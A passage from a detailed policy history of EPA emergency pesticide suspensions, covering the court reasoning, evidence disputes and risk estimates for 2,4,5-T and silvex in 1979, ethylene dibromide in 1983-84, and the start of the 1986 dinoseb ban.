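Judge Bazelon wrote in 1971 that, besides gathering information, hearings bring in the public, create a record that courts can review and let the registrant challenge the decision. The Administrator can reject a hearing's recommendation, but he has to explain why, and a court can then examine his reasons. In 1979 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan concluded from the heptachlor case that a suspension hearing serves only to gather information, which seems too narrow.

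Shell also complained that EPA's enforcement staff had privately urged Train to begin the suspension. The court allowed this because no one claimed that the staff had also lobbied him about the final decision.

### Who has to prove what

Train could overrule Perlman partly because the burden of proof was on the registrant. In the aldrin case, Shell had to show that the benefits outweighed the risks. When it objected that some substitutes made more work for farmers, Leventhal replied that convenience counts for little against a risk of cancer. EPA can also bear the burden, if it has evidence that a pesticide causes cancer in animals but decides to leave it on sale.

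Velsicol challenged this rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies generally and puts the "burden of proof" on whoever proposes an order, in this case EPA. Leventhal answered that the phrase meant only that EPA had to present enough evidence to start with, which left the burden of persuasion with the registrant.

The ruling became less secure after *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that "burden of proof" in the same provision means the burden of persuasion, the reading Velsicol had wanted. The provision makes an exception where another statute sets a different rule, so EPA can still argue that FIFRA sets one.

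## How much evidence is enough: 2,4,5-T and silvex in 1979

The federal government had been trying to restrict 2,4,5-T for nine years when EPA used its emergency power against the weedkiller in February 1979. EPA acted then because of a new study of miscarriages in rural Oregon. Other scientists soon found serious faults in the study. The judge who reviewed the ban upheld it, although he said he would not have ordered it himself, and the banned uses never came back.

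### A contaminant EPA could not measure

Timber companies sprayed 2,4,5-T from helicopters to stop alder and other broad-leaved trees from crowding out young conifers. Others used it to clear brush from pastures, roadsides and railway tracks. It also made up half of Agent Orange, the defoliant that US forces sprayed in Vietnam. Silvex is a close chemical relative of 2,4,5-T, and manufacturers could not make either one without producing traces of TCDD, the most poisonous dioxin.

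*Environmental Regulation and the Doctrine of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wagner, 1986) traces official concern about 2,4,5-T to tests made public in 1969. Mice and rats given large doses early in pregnancy had more deformed young than expected. The first restriction came in April 1970, under the old power to suspend at once. It suspended liquid products for use around the home and on lakes, ponds and ditch banks, according to the Department of the Interior's *Use of 2,4,5-T Suspended* (1970). A month later the government moved to cancel use on food crops.

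Dow and another manufacturer contested the cancellation for rice. They objected that the sample in the 1969 tests was unusually contaminated. It contained about 31 parts per million of TCDD, while Dow had reduced the level in its own product to 0.1. But when government scientists repeated the tests with purer 2,4,5-T, rats still had young with birth defects.

EPA planned a 1974 hearing on every use but canceled it that June. It wanted to know whether TCDD was building up in people and their food, but the laboratory method for detecting such tiny amounts was not yet reliable.

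The animal evidence kept getting stronger. At the University of Wisconsin, after 12 months, more than 65% of the monkeys fed TCDD at 500 parts per trillion had died. In April 1978 EPA opened a full review of the risks and benefits of 2,4,5-T, largely because of such studies. The agency still had little evidence that people were taking in TCDD. Of 67 samples of beef fat from cattle that had grazed on treated land, only eight contained a detectable amount of TCDD.

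### The letter from Alsea

Bonnie Hill, a teacher in the small town of Alsea, Oregon, had a miscarriage in the spring of 1975. Two years later she read about Wisconsin research in which monkeys miscarried after small doses of TCDD. Hill told Mother Earth News that she then asked former students about their miscarriages and heard that nearly all had happened in spring, the main spraying season. She collected spraying records from government agencies and timber companies and mapped them against the women's homes.

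On 11 April 1978 Hill and seven other women wrote to EPA. Their letter, which EPA Journal's *The Voices of Government* (1979) printed in full, listed ten spring miscarriages since 1973 in a population of under 1,000. The only miscarriage they knew of outside spring was in October, and that woman lived in an area sprayed in September. Later accounts give slightly different numbers of women and miscarriages. The women asked for an investigation, and for spraying to stop in Oregon until someone had proved the herbicides safe, but they did not claim that spraying was the cause.

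A cluster like this is a good reason to investigate, but it cannot also confirm that the pattern is real, because the people who notice a pattern have already picked out the cases that form it. In EPA's first inquiry, known as Alsea I, investigators gave nine women a questionnaire and sent the answers to ten reviewers, mostly obstetricians and gynaecologists. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, all ten concluded that the data did not show that spraying was the cause. Hill complained that EPA had given the reviewers only state and county figures for comparison. Alsea had less than 2% of the county's population, so even a large local increase would barely have changed the county figures.

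In October 1978 EPA approached Colorado State University about a larger study. It wanted the results before spraying resumed in March.

### What Alsea II measured

The result was the *Report of Assessment of a Field Investigation of Six-Year Spontaneous Abortion Rates* (1979), usually called Alsea II. It compared rates of spontaneous abortion, or miscarriage, in an area of sprayed forest around Alsea with those in a control area on Oregon's eastern border. A nearby urban area where no one sprayed 2,4,5-T served as a second comparison.

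From seven hospitals they collected records of women admitted for miscarriages before 20 weeks of pregnancy, from 1972 to 1977. For each area and month they then calculated an index:

abortion index = miscarriages treated in hospital ÷ live births

They reported three main results:

- Over the six years, the index was significantly higher in the study area than in either of the others.
- The index rose and fell in a cycle of about four months in all three areas, with an outstanding peak in June in the study area.
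- The study area's index was correlated with the pounds of 2,4,5-T sprayed in the Alsea Basin two or three months earlier.

The researchers added that "correlation does not necessarily mean causation". That warning mattered because the index also had a seasonal cycle in the areas without spraying, so something other than 2,4,5-T must have been moving it. Spraying is seasonal too, and two seasonal series will often line up if one is shifted by a month or two. The June peak was more suggestive than the correlation because it was much sharper in the sprayed area.

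About three-quarters of the spraying took place in the second half of the period, so if the herbicide caused miscarriages, the pattern should have been stronger after 1974. The researchers also split the data into two three-year periods and said this "confirmed and enhanced" their conclusions, but they had to estimate the number of births for that analysis.

### From the study to an immediate ban

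EPA combined Alsea II with the animal studies. In one, a daily dose of 0.002 micrograms of TCDD per kilogram of body weight harmed the fetuses of monkeys. In another, Dow's own recently completed study, rats received 0.001 micrograms per kilogram a day, and in some generations significantly more pups were born dead or died within three weeks. That was the lowest dose Dow tested, so nobody had found a safe dose.

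To match the rats' dose, a 60-kilogram woman would have to take in about 0.06 micrograms of TCDD a day. If foresters sprayed two pounds of 2,4,5-T per acre and it contained 0.1 parts per million of TCDD, she would have to take in all the TCDD from nearly three square metres of forest every day. One spraying seems unlikely to cause such an intake, though TCDD might reach people through streams and game, and humans could be more sensitive than rats.

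Alsea II contained no measurements of exposure. Because the miscarriages were consistent with the animal studies, EPA concluded in its order that it was "reasonable and in the public interest to assume" that the women had been exposed. This reasoning is partly circular, because EPA inferred exposure from the miscarriages and then used exposure to explain them. EPA had dropped its case in 1974 because it could not show that TCDD was reaching people, and it still could not show this in 1979.

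EPA did not wait for a suspension hearing because a hearing of three and a half months would have ended after most of the season's spraying. It received the report in late January or early February, and spraying in the Alsea Basin peaked from March to May. EPA estimated that the uses it banned could expose nearly four million people. Those uses accounted for about 74% of the 9.3 million pounds of 2,4,5-T used each year. EPA considered the benefits of continued use over the few months of a hearing nominal, since other herbicides were available.

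No one had studied silvex and miscarriage in people. EPA included it because it was chemically similar to 2,4,5-T and contained TCDD, and because many users would probably have switched to it. Unlike in the aldrin case, EPA banned the likely substitute at the same time. This was sensible if TCDD was the danger, but it made the silvex order depend on evidence about 2,4,5-T.

The orders did not cover use on rice and rangeland, partly because EPA thought people were less exposed there than around Alsea. EPA also left 2,4-D, a related weedkiller that does not contain TCDD, on the market. Hill said that foresters had always sprayed 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T together. If so, Alsea II could not have separated their effects.

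### Dow's case against the study

Dow and the other plaintiffs sued on 6 March. Judge Harvey refused to lift the ban the next day, heard four days of testimony in April and ruled on 12 April. The question was whether EPA had made a clear error of judgment in finding an emergency, meaning that serious harm was substantially likely during the suspension hearing. He listed five factors to consider:

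| Factor | What EPA had | How far the plaintiffs disputed it |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the harm | Miscarriage | Hardly. They conceded that TCDD was extremely toxic to the fetuses of some animals |
| Immediacy | Spraying due in March | Hardly |
| Probability | Animal studies and Alsea II | This was the main dispute |
| Benefits of use during the hearing | A short period, with substitutes available | They disputed it but brought little evidence |
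| Information available to EPA | The same studies | Through their criticisms of Alsea II |

The plaintiffs' most serious objection was to the hospital records. Many women who miscarry see a doctor outside a hospital or see none, and the plaintiffs argued that doctors around Alsea were more likely to send patients to hospital. Suppose, for example, that each area has 1,000 births and 150 miscarriages, so the women face the same risk. If 20% of the miscarriages reach a hospital in the control area and 30% do in the study area, the index is 0.030 in the control area and 0.045 in the study area, which is 50% higher.

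Harvey accepted EPA's assumption that hospitals treated the same share of miscarriages in both areas. There was not enough time to trace every miscarriage before March, and the plaintiffs had offered opinions but no hard data showing that the shares differed. EPA had no hard data either, but under this kind of review the lack of data counted against the plaintiffs, who had to show that EPA's conclusion had no foundation at all.

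They also complained that the researchers had used emergency-room records from only some hospitals, that some hospitals had withheld information, and that diagnoses were unreliable. The study left out hospitals in Idaho, where some women from the control area had gone, and this would have made the control area look healthier than it was. Harvey agreed that these points cast doubt on the study but found them too speculative to overturn the order.

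The statistical criticisms troubled Harvey more. Two experts for the plaintiffs said that a simple test showed no significant relationship between spraying and miscarriage. The plaintiffs added that any relationship came from an unusual number of cases in June 1976. They suggested two other explanations, an influx of temporary residents in summer and a larger share of women of child-bearing age in the study area. The second is weak because the index divides by births, and more women of child-bearing age would also mean more births. Harvey thought the criticisms called the study into "serious question". But other witnesses had testified that the data still suggested a link, and he "reluctantly" concluded that EPA could rely on the study in part.

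Harvey gave less weight to two further arguments. In 1976 an industrial accident at Seveso, Italy, had exposed the public to large amounts of TCDD, and early data showed no large rise in miscarriages. EPA's own expert conceded that there should have been a large rise if Alsea II was right. Harvey discounted the Seveso studies because their researchers had trouble collecting data and he had seen only incomplete, second-hand accounts. Dow's witness Dr Gehring testified that the women around Alsea could not have taken in enough TCDD to harm a pregnancy. His calculation assumed a known safe dose, but there was none, and there was evidence that TCDD could reach people through water, food and skin.

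The hearing produced very little evidence on silvex for either side. Harvey found "minimal evidence" supporting EPA's decision, and that was enough to uphold it. The plaintiffs' evidence on benefits mostly concerned the longer term, but the question was what users would lose over about four months.

Before the hearing, Dow had also argued that EPA ignored criticism of Alsea II from its own employees and contractors, and failed to consult some of the officials already reviewing 2,4,5-T. Dow brought no testimony on this, and Harvey rejected the argument in a footnote.

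The judge upheld both orders "with great reluctance", adding that the court "would not in its judgment have ordered the emergency suspensions" on the information EPA had. But Congress had given the decision to EPA, and he could not substitute his own.

### What other scientists made of Alsea II

Other scientists were free to disagree with EPA. Wagner, Witt and colleagues at Oregon State University concluded in *A Scientific Critique of the EPA Alsea II Study and Report* (1979) that any relationship between herbicides and miscarriages around Alsea "is not apparent and cannot be tested" with the study's data. Britain's Advisory Committee on Pesticides rejected the miscarriage rates as scientifically and statistically invalid and saw no satisfactory evidence that the women had been exposed (Hansard, 1979). The committee was defending its own position, since it had consistently advised that 2,4,5-T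 was safe. Authorities in Australia and New Zealand also saw no reason for further restrictions.

The criticism hardest to dismiss came from work EPA had paid for. Hatch and Kline (1981), in *Spontaneous Abortion and Exposure During Pregnancy to the Herbicide 2,4,5-T*, wrote that Alsea II's conclusions "may have been unwarranted". They gave three main reasons. The Alsea II researchers had spraying records for only 25% of the study area and assumed the rest was similar. They missed many miscarriages because they used only hospital records. They also had no information on individual women, including whether they were at home during the spraying.

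Hill agreed about the hospital records. Of the 11 miscarriages she had first looked into, only two had been treated in hospital. She took this to mean that EPA had found only a small share of the cases. Missing cases do make the comparison unreliable, because a small difference in how often women go to hospital can then produce a large difference in the index, but they are not by themselves evidence of a larger effect.

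Hatch and Kline also reported that forest owners aimed to treat only 2% to 4% of their land each year, so few residents were likely to be exposed in any one year. This makes a large area-wide effect hard to explain. If 4% of pregnant women were exposed, their miscarriage rate would have to be six times the normal one to raise the area's rate by a fifth. Drift or contaminated streams might have exposed many more people, but Alsea II had no data on either.

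None of this shows that spraying was harmless. A difference in hospital practice could explain why the study area had a higher index overall, but not the June peak, unless practice also changed with the season. After the order, EPA tested water around the women's homes and, according to Hill, found dioxin in the sediment of a stream that supplied one of the homes. This supports the possibility that people were exposed, but does not show how much dioxin they took in or whether it caused a miscarriage.

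Later research has not confirmed the link. Reviews in 1994 and 1996 of the herbicides used in Vietnam found inadequate or insufficient evidence for most of the reproductive harms they considered, including miscarriage, according to the National Academies. The 1996 review did find limited evidence of a link with spina bifida, a birth defect of the spine. Arbuckle, Savitz and colleagues studied farm families in Ontario and found that exposure to phenoxy herbicides, the group that includes 2,4,5-T, in the first three months of pregnancy was generally not associated with miscarriage. Exposure before conception was associated with more than double the risk of early miscarriage, but the estimate was imprecise and depended on how the researchers defined "early". A delay of two or three months between exposure and miscarriage, as at Alsea, could put exposure close to conception, so this result leaves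 open the possibility of a link.

The suspension made the question harder to answer. Hatch and Kline pointed out that once foresters stopped spraying, researchers could study the effects only by looking back at past exposure. Rice growers were still using 2,4,5-T, but the doses and pattern of exposure were different from those in forestry.

### How EPA checked the study

At Congress's prompting, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, examined how EPA had checked the study. GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency's Procedures for Suspending a Pesticide* (1980) found that EPA had no written policy for reviewing such studies. Officials said they sometimes asked outside experts to review a study's design and usually had two to four of them review the results. They had skipped outside review for the Oregon studies because of time pressure. GAO found little documentation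 of any review of the results.

EPA had also waived the usual consultation with its Scientific Advisory Panel. GAO wanted Congress to change the law so that EPA would have to seek the panel's advice, or write rules for doing so, before issuing a final suspension order. EPA could still have issued an emergency order first and had the panel examine the evidence while that order was in force.

### The registrations end without a ruling

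The expedited hearing opened in the spring of 1979 and was supposed to last about three months. It would have been the first full test of EPA's evidence, but the registrants withdrew, which automatically confirmed the suspension. The argument moved to the much slower cancellation case.

In July 1979 EPA proposed further action on the uses it had spared, including rice and rangeland. Its supporting documents relied on animal tests and estimates of exposure, and did not mention Alsea II. The Scientific Advisory Panel broadly accepted EPA's reading of the animal studies but saw no "immediate or substantial hazard" and thought a hearing inappropriate while the evidence had such large gaps. EPA replied that those gaps were a reason to hold a hearing. In December it combined all the uses of both weedkillers in a single case.

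The hearing began on 14 March 1980. Over about a year, more than 100 witnesses testified on the risks alone, filling 23,000 pages of transcript. Dow wanted the Wisconsin TCDD studies, and the EPA judge issued subpoenas for several of them over the objections of EPA's lawyers, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1980). The judge later dropped the demand for two studies, and the researchers refused to hand over the rest because they had not finished them.

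In March 1981 the hearing stopped for settlement talks, which lasted more than two years. Dow spent about $10 million on the case. By then the product was worth little, and Dow had stopped making it long before the talks began. On 14 October 1983 Dow asked EPA to cancel its registrations, saying it still considered 2,4,5-T safe but did not expect a purely scientific decision. The same day, EPA gave notice that it would cancel all other companies' registrations. Union Carbide and a coalition of 14 industry groups objected, but a new judge dismissed the remaining parties on 2 January 1985. The cancellations became final on 11 February 1985, without any judge having decided whether 2,4,5-T or silvex caused miscarriages.

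Wagner also reported an allegation about the settlement. After the 1979 order, EPA had collected tissue and environmental samples around Alsea to look for dioxin, but by 1985 it had not released all the results. A lawyer suing for their release claimed that Dow had given up its registrations in return for EPA's withholding the results. When Wagner wrote, the lawsuit was still going on and the claim was unproven.

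The case ended with an odd rule for old stock. Users had to dispose of 2,4,5-T labelled for the suspended uses, but could use up an identical product if its label listed a use that EPA had not suspended. Union Carbide could sell its remaining stock for the non-suspended uses until November 1985.

### Was the order reasonable?

Alsea II was not sound enough to show that 2,4,5-T caused miscarriages. Its main weaknesses were visible in February 1979, since the researchers knew they had only hospital records and partial spraying data, and no measurements of exposure. EPA overstated the case when it called the study "a dramatic and troubling new point of departure".

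The order is easier to defend than the study behind it. TCDD harmed fetuses at the lowest doses anyone had tested, and people living near sprayed land had not chosen the risk. If the ban was a mistake, users would have to use other herbicides for one spring, but if EPA wrongly waited, some women might lose pregnancies. Even a modest chance that the study was right could justify a ban lasting a few months.

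But EPA could have made this argument without Alsea II, and it had not done so the year before. Most of the animal evidence was already available in 1978, when EPA chose a long review. EPA was partly responsible for the shortage of time in February, because it might have finished the hearing before the March spraying if it had given notice of an ordinary suspension the previous autumn.

EPA also had several weeks between receiving the report and issuing the order, enough time for two or three outside statisticians to read it. They might not have changed the decision, but they could have stopped EPA from presenting a weak correlation as the evidence it had lacked.

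EPA based the order on one spring's benefits and risks, but the ban lasted almost six years. The registrants were largely responsible, because they abandoned the hearing that could have ended it sooner. Even so, EPA never had to show that its evidence for banning 2,4,5-T for a few months could justify banning it for several years.

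## How much an order covers: ethylene dibromide in 1983 and 1984

When EPA suspended the fumigant ethylene dibromide (EDB), four and a half years after 2,4,5-T, it had some measurements of how much of the chemical reached people, which it had lacked in the earlier case. By September 1983 officials had found EDB in groundwater in four states, and few people disputed that it caused cancer in rats and mice. The difficult part was deciding which uses to stop, whether to ban only sales or also use, and what to do about stock that people already had. EPA made different choices in its two emergency orders, the soil order of 30 September 1983 and the grain order of 3 February 1984.

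### A separate decision for each use

US manufacturers made more than 300 million pounds of EDB a year, most of it for leaded gasoline. EPA left gasoline out of its decision, saying people took in far less EDB from gasoline vapour than from farm uses. According to Aidala, New York State calculated a higher overall risk than EPA did, partly because it counted EDB in outdoor air.

About 20 million pounds of ethylene dibromide a year went into pesticides. Farmers injected over 90% of this into the soil before planting to kill nematodes, microscopic worms that destroy roots. The table shows what EPA decided on 30 September for each use. The quantities come from Simpson (1984), another background paper for Congress, and are for different years.

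| Use | Pounds a year | EPA's estimate of the benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil fumigation | About 18 million | $40 million a year | Emergency suspension |
| Milling machinery | 465,000 | No figure announced | Cancellation, which a hearing request would delay |
| Stored grain | 57,500 | No figure announced | Same |
| Quarantine treatment of citrus and tropical fruit | 83,500 | $29 million | Phase-out by 1 September 1984 |
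| Felled logs | Small | No figure announced | Cancellation, which a hearing request would delay |
| Beehives, stored clothing and furniture, Japanese beetle control | Small | No figure announced | Allowed to continue with new labels |

EPA described the $29 million as the benefit of "post-harvest fumigation". It was probably referring to fruit, because Aidala, drawing on EPA's supporting document, gave a similar figure of $30 million for the citrus trade that could be lost under a ban. Most of that trade was grapefruit for Japan, which required treatment against fruit flies. For grain and milling, EPA had argued in 1980 that farmers and others would lose very little, according to a *Science* article reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Ethylene Dibromide (EDB)* (1985), a collection of press reports.

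On these figures, a pound of EDB was worth about $2 when used on soil and roughly $350 when used on fruit. The exposure also differed, since the soil use put the chemical into wells and the fruit use put it into food. A single decision for the whole chemical would have hidden these differences.

In 1980 EPA planned to keep allowing soil fumigation with EDB, but discoveries of the chemical in groundwater, beginning in Georgia in March 1982, led the agency to reverse that plan. Florida banned EDB in soil in July 1983, two months before EPA did, and by early 1984 studies there had found EDB in 500 wells. EPA estimated that drinking water with one part per billion (ppb) of EDB for a lifetime would cause 1.5 extra cancers per 1,000 people. One Florida well contained 300 to 600 ppb.

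The risk of contaminating groundwater was a good reason to act before a hearing. EPA Journal's *A Review of Environmental Progress* (1984) warned that contaminated groundwater may be impossible to clean up, so another season of soil fumigation could have done damage that a later ban would not undo. Residues in food, by contrast, would gradually disappear once people stopped treating grain.

EPA also considered the food risk too high to allow permanently. It estimated that residues in grain products could cause as many as three extra cancers per 1,000 people over a lifetime. But it did not think the extra risk during cancellation hearings justified an immediate ban. If risk builds up evenly over 70 years, three in 1,000 becomes about one in 12,000 over a two-year cancellation case and one in 70,000 over a four-month suspension hearing.

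### Old stock and treated grain

Letting growers use up the EDB they had was hard to reconcile with the reason for the soil order, because existing stock could contaminate wells as easily as new EDB. EPA may have had practical reasons. It could monitor the 53 or so companies that made EDB products more easily than thousands of farms, and growers barred from using their stock would have had to dispose of a toxic liquid safely.

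The grain order, which also banned use, probably left much less unusable stock than a similar rule for soil would have, because grain and milling together used only about half a million pounds a year. Both orders were stricter than the 1974 order against aldrin and dieldrin. Leventhal recorded that EPA let people sell and use stock of those pesticides made before its notice.

Sources disagree about when the grain order took effect. Congressional Research Service (1984) supports Zinn's account of a month's delay, while William Havender, a biologist who criticised the ban, wrote that it applied the same day.

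Neither order covered food that already contained EDB. The country had 7.7 billion bushels of grain in storage, and estimates of the share containing EDB ranged from 2% to more than 50%, according to Zinn. An EPA official expected the residues to take three to five years to disappear. In the meantime, EPA needed to limit residues in food, which it did under a different law.

### Florida's tests and the grain order

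There were no such limits in 1983. In 1956, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had exempted grain fumigation with EDB, believing that the chemical disappeared during processing.

Florida began testing food for EDB in September 1983. On 20 December it ordered shops to stop selling grain products with detectable EDB, meaning more than 1 ppb. The ban eventually covered 76 products, including well-known brands of cake and muffin mix. The products typically contained 15 to 20 ppb, though one sample had 755. Other states then found EDB in food sold in their shops. On 5 January 1984 EPA said it was considering an emergency suspension of EDB's use on grain and in milling, and it issued one on 3 February.

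The same day, EPA recommended three limits:

- 900 ppb in raw grain
- 150 ppb in flour, mixes and other products that still need cooking
- 30 ppb in ready-to-eat food such as bread and cold cereal

The limits are lower at each stage of processing because much of the EDB escapes during milling and baking. Most food already met the limits. In several thousand samples, about 2% of stored grain exceeded them, as did 1% of wheat mixes, 7% of corn mixes and 1% to 2% of ready-to-eat products.

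The limits were voluntary until 23 April, and states could set stricter ones even after that. New York chose 300, 50 and 10 ppb, and Massachusetts allowed only 1 ppb in any food. A strict limit in one state could increase exposure in another. Quaker Oats confirmed that it had taken back two products that failed the Massachusetts test and redistributed them, according to a Washington Post article in the Congressional Research Service collection.

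### Did public alarm force the order?

In *EDB and the Marigold Option*, Havender blamed state officials, environmentalists and the press for pushing EPA Administrator William Ruckelshaus into the grain order. He argued that there was no emergency. He took EPA's estimate of three cancers per 1,000 people and divided it by ten, because workers exposed to much more EDB had developed far fewer cancers than an earlier EPA model predicted. He then calculated that three more months of exposure carried a risk of about one in a million.

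The tenfold reduction is doubtful. Havender admitted that the worker studies were small, and Simpson thought they could not adequately measure the cancer risk. Without the reduction, Havender's method still gives a risk of only about one in 93,000.

Havender (1984) made a better argument in *What Wasn't Said About EDB*. EPA said new tests of thousands of retail foods had made an immediate ban necessary. But its September estimate had assumed that residues averaged 34 ppb, based on flour from the government's school lunch programme. In 2,800 of the new samples, the average was 2.4 ppb. EPA had been willing to let fumigation continue during hearings when it thought residues were 14 times higher.

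Havender attributed the 2.4 figure to "later analysis", so EPA may not have had it on 3 February. But EPA must have known the approximate average by 8 February. That day it released its 118-page justification, and one of its staff told a Senate committee briefing that grain products in a typical diet contained about 3 ppb. The Grocery Manufacturers of America had told the committee in January that the average was 2 ppb or less.

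EPA officials did not describe the danger as urgent. Richard Johnson, who led the agency's work on EDB, told *Science* in an article published on the day of the order that EDB was not a health crisis and that another year would make little difference. A month later, EPA Journal reported Ruckelshaus as saying that EDB's risks built up over a long time and that it posed no "acute short-term health risk". His statement makes it harder to argue that serious harm was substantially likely within four months, though he was not conceding that the order was unlawful. The courts had accepted that a slow illness can count as such harm if the exposure happens soon.

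The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, had already refused union requests for an emergency limit on workers' exposure to EDB, saying there was no documented evidence of an emergency. Its ordinary limit allowed airborne concentrations that had caused tumours in animals. Workers faced a much larger risk than people eating muffins, but the risk to workers had attracted less public attention.

There is still a reasonable case for the grain order. Under EPA's model, four months of exposure at the lower average of 2.4 ppb would add a cancer risk of about one in a million, or about 240 eventual cancers among some 235 million Americans. The order could have prevented only some of them, because people would have kept eating grain treated earlier. But it probably cost little too, at least for millers, most of whom had stopped using EDB by the end of September.

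Havender thought residue limits would have been enough, since a few badly contaminated batches caused most of the problem. In February, however, nobody had to follow EPA's limits. In March, at least five states still had no standard for grain products, and some were not testing food at all. If fumigation had continued, more EDB would have entered the food supply before anyone could reliably enforce a limit.

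Public pressure probably explains the timing of the order better than the residue figures do. The new tests showed that EDB was widespread, with high levels in a few products, but also that the average person was eating less of it than EPA had assumed. Ruckelshaus was aware of the pressure. When the soil order was in the news, he complained that the country was looking for a "chemical of the month", according to Time's *The EPA announces and proposes but is haunted by the past*. No registrant appealed either suspension, so no judge had to decide whether there was an emergency.

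### Too late and too narrow?

Environmental groups thought EPA had done too little. They demanded a ban on all uses, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US government establishes ban on pesticide EDB* reported. The Natural Resources Defense Council said it would sue for stricter, mandatory food limits.

Their complaint about delay was well founded. EPA's 1980 review discussed studies from 1978 that had found EDB in flour and baked goods, and witnesses told a House committee in March 1984 that there had been some knowledge of residues as early as 1965. EPA's own scientists had found EDB in every sample of school lunch flour they tested. In 1980 the agency estimated the lifetime cancer risk from food at three in 10,000, 300 times the level at which it had sometimes regulated.

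When EPA began its review in 1977, it expected the work to take 43 weeks. Industry contested the findings at each stage, and the work nearly stopped after the Reagan administration took office in 1981. EPA officials told *Science* that John Todhunter, then in charge of pesticides, had cut the staff doing such reviews from 128 to about 20. When EPA returned to EDB in the summer of 1983, Johnson's team wrote a new report in two weeks.

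This delay also supports part of Havender's case. If EPA had issued cancellation notices soon after its 1980 proposal, it could have completed a hearing of one to two years and ended the grain uses by 1983 without an emergency order. Food residues had become a more urgent political issue, but much of the evidence was several years old.

Ruckelshaus replied that the new limits would be "fully protective of public health" while treated grain moved through the food supply. EPA also said that its 1980 review had somewhat underestimated residues in stored grain. Neither point explains why the agency had waited three years. New York's health department objected that EPA had considered only cancer when setting the limits, and that EDB could also harm reproduction.

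Critics also asked why the grain order did not cover fruit. Senator David Durenberger said that a level unsafe in a muffin was unsafe in orange juice too. Growers did not fumigate fruit meant for juice, and EPA estimated that only 2% of the fresh citrus eaten in the country had been treated. On 2 March Ruckelshaus declined to issue an emergency order for fruit. He said that domestic use on citrus had almost stopped and that the parties contesting cancellation had agreed in principle to end that use for the US market by 1 September.

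EPA instead set a temporary limit for citrus and papaya of 250 ppb in the whole fruit, or about 30 ppb in the edible part. For imports, this was more useful than a suspension. Suspending American registrations could not stop growers abroad from using EDB, but the FDA could turn away fruit that exceeded the limit. About 50 samples of imported citrus had contained between 1.3 and 2,200 ppb in the edible part.

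The agreement did not cover fruit for export. In February 1985 EPA reversed an earlier decision and allowed fumigation of citrus bound for Japan for another four months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). This left the people handling the fruit unprotected, although American shoppers were protected by then. A union official said the decision would make "sacrificial lambs" of several hundred Florida drivers, dockers and warehouse workers.

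### Banning one fumigant at a time

Both orders covered only EDB, so users could switch to other chemicals that EPA knew less about. Havender complained that EPA never mentioned in its 286-page supporting document the lack of cancer data on phosphine and methyl bromide, the two main substitutes for EDB on grain. Phosphine was also highly flammable, a serious drawback around grain dust. Early results from a rat study, reported within weeks of the grain order, indicated that methyl bromide caused cancer.

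The problem was probably smaller for milling machinery. Simpson reported that industry analysts expected mills to rely on more frequent cleaning and better equipment, though Havender warned that mills would have to fill whole buildings with gas to replace a few gallons of EDB.

Many farmers who treated soil had already switched fumigants once, turning to EDB after EPA banned a related chemical, DBCP, in the late 1970s. Florida officials hoped to replace EDB with Telone II, but its manufacturer, Dow, withdrew it for that use after a study found it caused rare cancers in animals.

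Ruckelshaus acknowledged the danger of "merely exchanging the devil we know for the one we don't know". EPA had dealt with a similar problem in 1979 by suspending silvex along with 2,4,5-T. Canada went further with grain fumigants, suspending EDB and four others together on 23 January 1984, eleven days before EPA's grain order. Users could not switch from one of those five to another, but methyl bromide and aluminium phosphide, which produces phosphine, stayed on the market while Canadian officials reviewed them.

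## What must be weighed before acting: dinoseb in 1986

EPA had decided on each use of ethylene dibromide separately, but on 7 October 1986 it banned every use of the weedkiller dinoseb at once, from peanuts in the Southeast to raspberries in Washington State. Growers in the Pacific Northwest sued. The trial judge accepted EPA's evidence that dinoseb was dangerous, but the growers won because EPA had hardly looked at what the ban would cost them. EPA is not known to have lost in court over any other emergency suspension.

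### The weedkiller and the new studies

Farmers had used dinoseb for almost 40 years, mostly to kill broad-leaved weeds on contact. In its order, published in the Federal Register, EPA estimated annual use at nearly nine million pounds, 40% of it on soybeans. Growers treated about half the country's potato acreage with it, usually to kill the vines shortly before harvest so that machines could dig up the crop.

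Dinoseb is poisonous because it stops cells from storing the energy they get from food. It also passes easily through skin. In 1983 a Texas farmworker died after a backpack sprayer apparently leaked dinoseb onto his body. Between 1981 and 1985, California doctors reported an average of eight internal poisonings a year from dinoseb and its chemical relatives, although growers there used only a fraction of the national total.

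In late June 1986 registrants sent EPA two studies that made the agency much more concerned. These were probably the two new birth defect studies on which the order mainly relied. In one, researchers gave pregnant rabbits 1, 3 or 10 milligrams of dinoseb per kilogram of body weight a day. At the highest dose, 11 of 16 litters included young with defects, many of them in the brain or spine. The mothers showed no sign of poisoning, which suggested that a pregnant woman could take in a harmful dose without feeling ill. In the other study, the highest dose slowed bone growth in unborn rats and gave some extra ribs, though it also reduced the mothers' weight.

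The evidence about men was older. In a 1982 study, rats that ate dinoseb for 11 weeks had fewer sperm, some of them malformed, and recovered only partly or not at all. A 1981 study in mice found damage to the testes at every dose.

To judge the danger to workers, EPA calculated a margin of safety:

margin of safety = highest dose with no observed effect in animals ÷ worker's estimated dose

EPA took 3 milligrams per kilogram as the no-effect dose and normally wanted a margin of at least 100. Someone who poured dinoseb from open containers and sprayed it on soybean fields before the crop came up would receive about 12 milligrams per kilogram a day. That was more than the dose that deformed the rabbits, and it gave a margin of 0.25. For potato growers in Maine the margin was 5. The highest margin EPA found for any job was 70, for pilots spraying soybeans late in the season.

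These estimates were rough because EPA took most of its exposure figures from studies of other pesticides and assumed that all the dinoseb on a worker's skin entered the body. But the few measurements of dinoseb itself showed exposures at least as high. Even if only a tenth of it got through the skin, the soybean worker's margin would rise to just 2.5.

Uniroyal, one of the manufacturers, said dinoseb was safe when used as directed, though it had not yet seen the new studies, according to a newsletter on the environmental website EJnet.

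### Why EPA banned every use

EPA considered less drastic measures and rejected them all. Sealed loading equipment and enclosed tractor cabs still left safety margins well below 100. Waterproof suits could cause heat stress, and because dinoseb poisoning also raises body temperature, a worker might mistake poisoning for overheating from the suit. EPA thought a rule against women handling dinoseb would be hard to enforce. The rule would also not protect men, or women exposed to drifting spray or contaminated laundry.

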